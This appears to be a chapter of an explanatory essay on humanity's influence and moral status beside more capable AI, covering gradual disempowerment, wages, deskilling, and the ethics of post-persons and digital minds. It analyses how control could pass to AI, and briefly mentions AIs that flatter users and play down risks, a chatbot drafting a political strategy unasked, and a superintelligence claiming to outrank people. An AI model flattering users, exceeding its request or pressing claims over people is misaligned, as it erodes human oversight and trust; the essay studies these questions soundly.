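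Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea". For millennia, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to AI. Like Estlund, he holds that making better decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

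He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His views on that were mixed. He thought AI would save many lives, but that people might want to limit how far it builds its own successors, or slow some uses to protect jobs. He also accused unnamed rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, as Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

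The report is evidence that some Anthropic employees expect or favour a handover, though it relies on anonymous sources. It doesn't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. In public, he, Altman and Wang all reject that idea, and all three lead AI work at companies that sell or develop systems to automate more and more tasks. Amodei's complaint about slogans is therefore fair, but The Straits Times noted that he didn't say where the limits on AI building AI should be. Anthropic had told investors that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next.

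His distinction between governing and doing tasks works for a task like driving a car, but many tasks are also exercises of authority. Estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending and deciding which streets get flood defences first are both tasks, and somebody may go to prison or lose their home as a result. Estlund's question still applies in such cases, whatever the company that made the AI calls the work.

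Some people in the industry expect control to pass to AI whether or not anyone chooses it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus" and urged an audience at Harvard to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but he saw no other option.

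People can consent to an arrangement only if they could realistically refuse it, so resignation of this kind isn't consent. Regular votes on whether to renew an AI's powers, as in Rost's imagined case, would give people that choice only if they could still do the work without the AI.

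## What influence people might keep

A government can't collect taxes, fight a war or run schools without large numbers of people willing to do the work, so even a dictator has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI could do the work instead, people would need another source of influence, or another reason to expect good treatment.

| How people might live beside more capable AI | What would protect them | What could remove the protection |
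|---|---|---|
| They still do work that others need | They can strike, resign or refuse an order | AI that does the same work for less |
| They live on what they own | Property rights and taxes on AI | A state that no longer needs them |
| They direct AI as a tool | Control over what it can reach, and time to adapt | Very fast change, or loss of their own skills |
| AI looks after them | Its concern for them | A change in its aims, or a mistake about what is good for them |

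### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize it. The paper first observes that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems working for them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company. The systems' dependence on human work and thought may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

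You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas work for wages, and you can afford it because someone pays for your work. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI took over most jobs, that money would go elsewhere by default, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that had people review every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

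Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out along with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can become. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an idea might flourish even if it only harmed people.

Rulers need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived off AI profits to today's "rentier states", which get most of their money from oil or other resources. These governments rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. AI soldiers and police would also make revolt, the last resort against a bad government, much harder.

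A well-functioning state might protect people from an economy that no longer served them, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But this would make people dependent on the state when it no longer needed them.

In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

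The loss of influence could be hard to notice, partly because an AI can control a decision without making it, by choosing the options, as Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* A mayor might choose freely among three flood plans after an AI has rejected 497 others that the mayor never sees. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean that people were losing influence, but it could also mean that the recommendations had improved.

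### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

People could still have something to sell even if AI were better than them at every job. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, writing about trade between countries. Suppose a person and an AI-run robot can each do two jobs.

| In one hour | Reports written | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

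The robot is better at both cleaning rooms and writing reports, but in the time it takes to clean a room, it could write five reports. In the time the person takes to clean a room, they could write only a tenth of a report, so economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If the two sides trade one report for each room, the person can spend an hour cleaning ten rooms and get ten reports, instead of writing one. The robot's owner gives up ten reports but saves half an hour of robot time, in which the robot can write 50.

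So both sides gain, but the argument doesn't show that the person can live on the proceeds. Nobody will pay a person more for a job than a machine would cost. If running the robot costs c an hour, and a person does h units of work in the time the robot does m, the hourly wage can't stay above

w = c × h / m.

While robots are scarce and an hour of robot time costs $40, a cleaner can earn up to $20 an hour. If companies build so many robots that the cost drops to $2, the cleaner can earn at most $1 an hour, and writing reports would pay two cents an hour.

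If a robot cleans a room for 10 cents, a person who cleans 100 rooms a day can earn at most $10. That would be plenty if food and rent had become cheap enough, and AI would make many things cheaper. But growing food takes land and energy, which AI companies also want. If they would pay $15 a day for the land and energy that keep one person alive, the cleaner would need at least 15 cents a room just to survive, and couldn't make a living from cleaning despite having a comparative advantage in it.

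Wages could rise for years before this happened. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last one. Wages might grow at first partly because cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, much as cheap bricks create work for bricklayers. Good wages early on would therefore be poor evidence of what would come later.

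### What happened to horses

Between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules there grew about sixfold, to more than 21 million. Trains beat horses over long distances, but horses still hauled the extra goods to and from the stations. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over the short trips and the farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

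This history is a good reason to doubt that being useful is enough to protect people, since horses were useful too until something cheaper replaced them. The biophysicist Gregory Stock is more optimistic in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, where he expects a superintelligence to have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it.

The comparison is weaker as a forecast for people. Horses couldn't learn a new trade, and few passengers cared whether a horse or a motor pulled the tram, whereas many patients may go on preferring a human nurse. Horses also owned nothing and couldn't vote. People who owned shares in tractor factories profited from tractors, even if they no longer worked.

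### Who would own the machines

The most detailed criticism of the disempowerment argument is based on ownership. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own companies, land and computers. If AIs earn no wages either, all income goes to owners, who are human. Competition might push an owner to let AI manage a portfolio without supervision, but it gives nobody a reason to let the AI keep the profits.

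Davidson expects great inequality instead. If shares grow twentyfold, someone with $50,000 of them becomes a millionaire, and someone with none gets nothing. A small group of owners and officials could end up with almost all the power, which would be bad for everyone else, but some humans would still be in charge. Davidson thinks that for all humans to lose power, the AIs would usually have to be misaligned, meaning they don't reliably serve the people they work for. Davidson guesses that humans losing all power with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

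Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't if she loses her shares. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost influence to industrialists. People can also keep formal power after they lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in the rates. One critic objected that this took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, so it is a poor example of power being lost quietly.

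The two sides also disagree about whom the AIs would serve. Davidson imagines presidents and chief executives with truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were losing control. The defenders expect a ministry's AI to serve the ministry, whose interests differ somewhat from those of any minister or citizen. They also expect cautious organisations to lose to their rivals. If two firms tell their AIs to make them as strong as possible, and one adds that its directors must stay in charge, the other will probably win. That seems right for day-to-day decisions, but a firm can let AI make all of these and still pay its profits to human shareholders.

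Davidson did build a version that seemed more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI are a shrinking minority. No AI seeks power, and most people get what they ask for at every step.

Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also push back with protests, new laws and new political movements, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before it arrives. The objection is fair to any scenario in which nobody resists, and Davidson similarly argues that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would have to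 succeed before AI could replace the people resisting.

### People in charge of a powerful tool

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained under human control. They reject the picture of AI as something like a second species. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it.

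Their prediction depends on the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time, because firms have to find out where a tool fails, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

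They also split intelligence into capability and power, in a passage that the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. An AI could design a better power grid than any engineer and still be unable to open a single switch if people haven't connected it to one. They picture people and organisations keeping control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. The distinction is sound, and people can act on it by choosing how much access to give AI. But it doesn't show that they will restrict access when a rival gains by granting it.

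The essay also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". That is hard to accept, because AI has already overtaken specialists in parts of mathematics and could do the same in other fields. But the essay's argument about power doesn't depend on this claim.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan qualified the theory further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk given in Seoul in July 2026, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doesn't believe any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The talk ended with a hope for "co-superintelligence". Weston and Foerster use the same word in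 *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) for what people and AI might achieve together if developers built systems to do research with people instead of replacing them.

Evidence from 2026 supports the theory's claim that change will be slow better than it supports the theory's reassuring side. In August, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* reported a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in which 37% said AI was adding to their organisation's operating profit. Inside AI companies, however, change has been fast, as the rising success rate of OpenAI's research agents shows. If AI that improves AI does cause a break with the past, that break will start where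 adoption is quickest.

Slow adoption also delays the question of what people will do, but it doesn't answer it. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they will move to when machines replace brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is controlling the machines. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes a similar hope, that people would come up with ideas for AI to carry out. His hope faded when a chatbot kept suggesting better ways to frame his questions. When he asked it for options on a shortage of care workers, it drafted the policy and then, without being asked, a political strategy for selling it.

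### Forgetting how to do the work

People who direct AI have to notice when it is wrong, and using AI can weaken that ability. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI during colonoscopies to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate was 22.4%. The researchers compared different patients in different months, so a heavier workload or some other change could explain part of the drop.

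Firmer evidence about learning comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the same year. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot. So the harm came largely from how the chatbot helped, which designers can change.

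People also hand over personal judgments. The essay *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations by Anthropic's researchers, who found users asking AI to write intimate apologies and settle their moral dilemmas. The AI risked seriously distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Transcripts can't show what users did next, or whether they would have judged better alone.

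People can credibly threaten to stop using an AI only if somebody else can do its job. Losing a skill often does little harm, as with navigating by the stars, but here it can remove the option to refuse. Suppose a city lets AI run its water supply for 30 years, and the engineers who knew how to run it by hand retire. The council can still vote on whether to renew the arrangement, but if it votes no, the city will have no water. Regular drills without the AI would preserve the city's ability to manage without it, though service would be worse on those days.

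### Pets, wards and ants

The United States has between six and seven million horses today, most of them kept because people enjoy riding, racing or looking at them. If people lost their economic value and their control, they might similarly depend on AI liking them or feeling responsible for them, as in Hinton's example of a mother and her baby.

A pet's safety depends on its owner's affection and on laws against cruelty that other people enforce. Even a well-loved cat has no say in whether its owner has it neutered. A legal ward has better protection, since a guardian must act in the ward's interests and a court can replace one who doesn't. But a court could hardly supervise a superintelligent guardian unless another AI did the judging. Children have the best prospects because they grow up and take over from their parents, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

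Kindness may not be enough either. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines the memoirs of humans who sincerely serve ants, each describing a different set of instructions.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease kills many colonies, and no human has ever studied disease |
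| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| The old tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus and carry on as before |
| Give information but never intervene | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act, but only in ways an ant could recognise | They lead sick ants away but may not use a fungicide |
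| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They occupy other planets to protect the ants, who must stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light |

Limits that an ant could understand also prevent the humans from saving the colonies. Without those limits, the humans do things that no ant could assess, and some of these are terrible. The last memoir comes closest to what many people hope for from AI, but the council's question may not have an answer, because an ant that could hold a view on space travel would be a very different creature.

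Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that the analogy with ants is imperfect, since ants didn't create humans. Many researchers may also be imagining a smaller gap in intelligence, where people could still follow a superintelligence's plans with enough time and help. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident the gap will be that small, but thinks it sensible to prepare for AI that is far ahead in only some abilities.

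People have one large advantage over the ants because they can say what they want. They can tell an AI to ask before it changes anything important, which works when the AI can explain the choice. When it can't, it has to leave the option unused, like the fungicide, or decide on people's behalf.

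## What losing first place would mean for human worth and moral status

Vincent Conitzer imagines ants that depend on humans who sincerely want to help them. People might one day depend on a superintelligence in the same way, and they might then feel less important. That feeling would not show that they were less important. A tennis champion who loses her title may be miserable for years, but nobody thinks she has lost any rights.

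### Three blows to human pride, and a fourth

Sigmund Freud (1917), in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, wrote that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign that they were lords of the world. Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, which people had believed lacked reason and immortal souls. Psychoanalysis, Freud's own field, then taught that much of the mind is unconscious and that the ego is "not master in its own house". He thought this blow was the most painful.

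The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls Freud's list "blatantly self-serving" but still finds it useful. He adds a fourth revolution and names Alan Turing as its champion. In this revolution, people come to share the world with machines that behave intelligently, sometimes more successfully than humans do, and that can predict and manipulate human choices. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi describes this change as "humbling, but also exciting".

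Freud's list of blows to human pride rests on shaky history. According to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, Freud wasn't the first to describe Copernicus and Darwin in this way. Many medieval Europeans also thought of the centre of the universe as its lowest point, and Dante put Satan there, so they had little reason to see leaving it as a demotion.

People seem to have got over all three blows, but this is only limited reassurance about a fourth. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud described what had always been true. People who accepted evolution could still do everything they could do before, and they still belonged to the most intelligent species on Earth. A superintelligence would end humans' position as the most intelligent, and it could also change how people earn a living and who makes decisions.

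### People whom machines have already overtaken

Lee Sedol, who won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016, retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He had also fallen out with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against a later version of AlphaGo, kept playing and won more international titles.

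Chess has done well since computers surpassed the best human players. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, though many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television drama brought in a lot of new players. Go has had no comparable boom, but the number of players in Japan was falling long before AlphaGo.

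People who could do sums quickly in their heads fared worse than chess players. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, Noah Smith recalls a great-uncle with this gift. Employers used to value such people highly, but now they are only a curiosity. Employers wanted the answer, while chess fans want to watch two people compete, just as people still watch Olympic sprinters even though cars are faster.

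Mathematicians fall somewhere between the two. They enjoy the search, but universities also pay them for results. Richard Borcherds, who won the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He expects people to go on doing mathematics anyway, as they do with chess, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, doubts the comparison in *Requiem for a Field?*. Human chess survived because people still play each other without help. Woit thinks mathematics may become more like a chess tournament in which everyone uses a program and some don't admit it.

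Some mathematicians have taken the change very hard. When OpenAI released its results in October 2026, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that they included 16 problems from his area. "I cried and it woke up my daughter," he said. A few months earlier, the doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire had written of a "profound spiritual crisis" in a post that Smith quotes. Hampshire's pleasure in learning mathematics was tied to discovering and creating it, and Hampshire expected that getting a new proof would soon feel like ordering a takeaway.

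Others have been calmer. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected how people study mathematics to change, but not the joy they get from it. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won one there, was confident that AI would very shortly surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do. He announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

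Tsimerman has also said that mathematics is no longer a good place to seek personal glory, but that people who want to understand it have good times ahead. Hindustan Times reported that Frank Calegari called this "completely correct" in November, after the Riemann proof appeared. The mathematician William Thurston had already put understanding first in a 1994 essay, quoted in The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, which measured success by whether mathematicians help people to understand and think more clearly. But a mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that over the past century the field came to attach more prestige to proofs than to understanding them.

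Tsimerman's advice is good for people who mainly want to understand mathematics, as long as humans can still understand AI's ideas. It leaves out people who want to contribute something that others need. That wish isn't vanity, since a doctor who never cared about fame might still be sad if nobody needed her any more. The advice also doesn't address how mathematicians would earn a living. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* warns that universities may stop supporting the slow work by which people absorb new results, the same work that Tsimerman and Calegari think is still worth doing.

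### Purpose when nobody needs the effort

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if AI did all the work, nobody was poor, and technology had solved every practical problem. People would lose their jobs, but the deeper change would be that many leisure activities also lost much of their point. A drug could keep people as fit as running does, a machine could choose better presents than they would, and a robot might be better at calming their children.

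Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and take part in traditions and relationships. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players of any game do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but her goal is to get it there by hitting it with a club, and no machine can do that for her. Purposes can also come from other people. If you promise a dying friend that you'll sing at the funeral, a better singer can't keep that promise for you.

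The survival of chess is good evidence that artificial purposes can absorb people for a lifetime, but some purposes need real stakes. A researcher could turn curing a disease into a game only by withholding an existing cure from patients. People who want to be useful in that way would have to find a different purpose.

Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from comparison with others. In a 2014 study of German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they officially retired, though little else about their lives had changed. They no longer belonged to a group that was supposed to be working. If everyone stopped working at the same time, people might feel less shame about it. But retired people can look back on a career and still live in a society that other people run, so their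 experience doesn't show how a whole generation would feel if nobody had ever needed its work.

### What people do to animals

Whether people would matter less is a question about moral status. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, says, following his fellow philosopher Allen Buchanan, that a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Its moral status is how much it counts compared with others. A worrying argument about this has two premises and a conclusion:

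1. People may kill animals for food and experiment on them because people are far more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.
3. So a superintelligence may do the same to people.

Someone who accepts the first premise and rejects the conclusion has to explain the difference. A good explanation could matter to a superintelligence that cared about morality, and to the developers who decide what values to teach it, though it wouldn't stop a superintelligence that didn't care about morality at all.

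People already reject the idea that greater intelligence gives one person authority over another. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the master of other people or their property. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, so he did not live by this principle, but few would now dispute it. The hard part is finding a basis for moral status that protects people less clever than Newton, and then applying it consistently to everyone else.

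| What moral status depends on | An adult chimpanzee | A newborn baby | A superintelligence that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How intelligent one is | Some status | Less than the chimpanzee | The highest |
| Being able to feel | Equal consideration | Equal consideration | None |
| Passing the threshold of personhood | Less than a person | Less than a person, unless potential counts | Full, if it can act on reasons and answer for what it does |
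| Being human | Less than a human | Full | None on this basis |

Hardly anyone believes that moral status depends on intelligence alone, because that would rank babies below chimpanzees. So people who defend eating meat by pointing to human intelligence usually rely on something else as well.

### Feeling, personhood and species

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being's interests count if it can suffer or enjoy life, and that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it. On this view, a superintelligence would have no more right to ignore a person's pain than a person has to ignore a pig's. Singer can consistently reject the argument's conclusion because he rejects its first premise. But his view also implies that most factory farming and many animal experiments are wrong, which most people have been unwilling to accept.

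Equal consideration can still lead to unequal treatment. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Thomas Douglas, 2012) discusses a view on which all beings that can feel have the same moral status. Someone who holds this view can still normally save a human before a dog, because the human has more or stronger interests at stake. A superintelligence with a much richer life than ours might have more at stake than we do. Singer's principle of equal consideration would then rule out ignoring people's interests, but it wouldn't guarantee that people came first.

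Buchanan's view gives people more protection. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold. A person, roughly, is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer for its own conduct. Everyone who can do these things has the same moral status, however well they do them. A superintelligence might reason far better than any human and still have the same status. This fits how people treat each other, since a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a foolish one.

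However, the threshold has problems at its lower edge, because some humans have, and always will have, cognitive abilities no higher than those of the most capable animals. Jeff McMahan (2009) points out in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. Nobody suggests doing this to a human with similar or lower abilities, even to save several people. McMahan thinks nobody has yet reconciled these beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that some critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive. These critics have reason to worry about how others might use the comparisons, but that doesn't explain why the two cases differ.

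Basing moral status on membership of the human species would include every human, but it would give a superintelligence little reason to respect humans. If people may favour humans because humans are their own kind, an AI may favour AIs for the same reason. The principle protects people only if being human has a special value that outsiders should also recognise, and its defenders would then have to say what that value is without appealing to intelligence.

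The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more modest loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought that anyone who debated whether the aliens were right would have misunderstood the situation, and that the proper question was "Which side are you on?" Loyalty of this kind gives people a reason to defend themselves, but it gives the aliens no reason to spare them.

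### Could anything rank above a person?

McMahan and Agar both think that beings with a higher moral status than people are possible. Agar calls them post-persons and mainly means enhanced humans. He accepts that personhood is a threshold but denies that it has to be the last one. A language school may divide its students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences between intermediate students don't change their class, but a big enough improvement moves a student up. Similarly, all people could have equal moral status without having the highest status possible.

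A higher status would have to include some protection that people lack. Buchanan regards persons as inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the good of others, which seems to leave no further protection to add. According to Agar, McMahan replies that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be right, for example, to sacrifice a few power-station workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. If killing a post-person to save 1,000 people would still be wrong, the post-person has the higher status.

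Nobody can say which ability would give a being a higher moral status than people have. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the kind of reasoning involved could do it, at least clumsily, and would qualify. As evidence that such a status exists, he points out that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more. He argues that practical reasoning can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if the series stopped at us.

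The apparent rise in moral status from rocks to sheep to people is weak evidence that status increases with intelligence. People made this ranking and put themselves at the top. Including rocks adds little, since they have no interests to weigh. That leaves only the step from sheep to people, and on Peter Singer's view, people have no higher status than sheep.

Agar also thinks people should defer to sincere post-persons about moral status, just as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But a mathematician can show him why. If x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting the first from the second gives 9x = 9, so x = 1. Post-persons would make a claim in their own favour, for reasons people couldn't follow. Their sincerity wouldn't make the claim trustworthy, since many slave owners sincerely believed in their own superiority.

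Agar's main fear is what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a higher being could benefit greatly by sacrificing a lower one. People don't allow lethal medical experiments on each other, however useful the results might be. One explanation is that people can reason and act on their reasons, which would remain true whatever else existed. Another is that nobody involved ranks higher than the people who would be sacrificed, which would stop being true once post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases. But a carrot has nothing to lose, so the monkeys are the only real example, and anyone who thinks those experiments are wrong has no reason to accept Agar's explanation.

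He argues that people should avoid creating post-persons, whose needs would come before theirs, since nobody has a duty to create such beings. He doesn't conclude that people should volunteer for sacrifice. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Gray, in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ours. Since philosophers disagree even about whether enhancement would raise or lower moral status, a superintelligence's claim to outrank people deserves considerable suspicion.

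### Minds that would gain more from the same resources

Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) that digital minds could have stronger claims than people even if both had equal moral status. They distinguish beings with a higher moral status from "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, need very little energy, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. If one could live a happy year on a hundredth of the resources a human needs, anyone trying to produce as much happiness as possible would choose a hundred such years over one human year.

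None of this follows from intelligence alone. A superintelligence that felt nothing would gain no well-being from anything, whereas a fairly simple mind might gain a lot. Nobody yet knows whether any AI system can feel. Companies could also build an AI that says it is suffering when it isn't, or one that suffers and never mentions it, so what an AI says would be poor evidence of whether it feels.

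A rule that maximised total happiness could leave people with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that both sides might give up very little in a compromise. Suppose digital super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources, almost everything they could have had, and humans received the remaining 0.01%. If the digital minds helped to make the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be 100 times today's entire economy. People could live very well on that without being the most intelligent beings or having the strongest claims, though they would need the digital minds to keep honouring the agreement.
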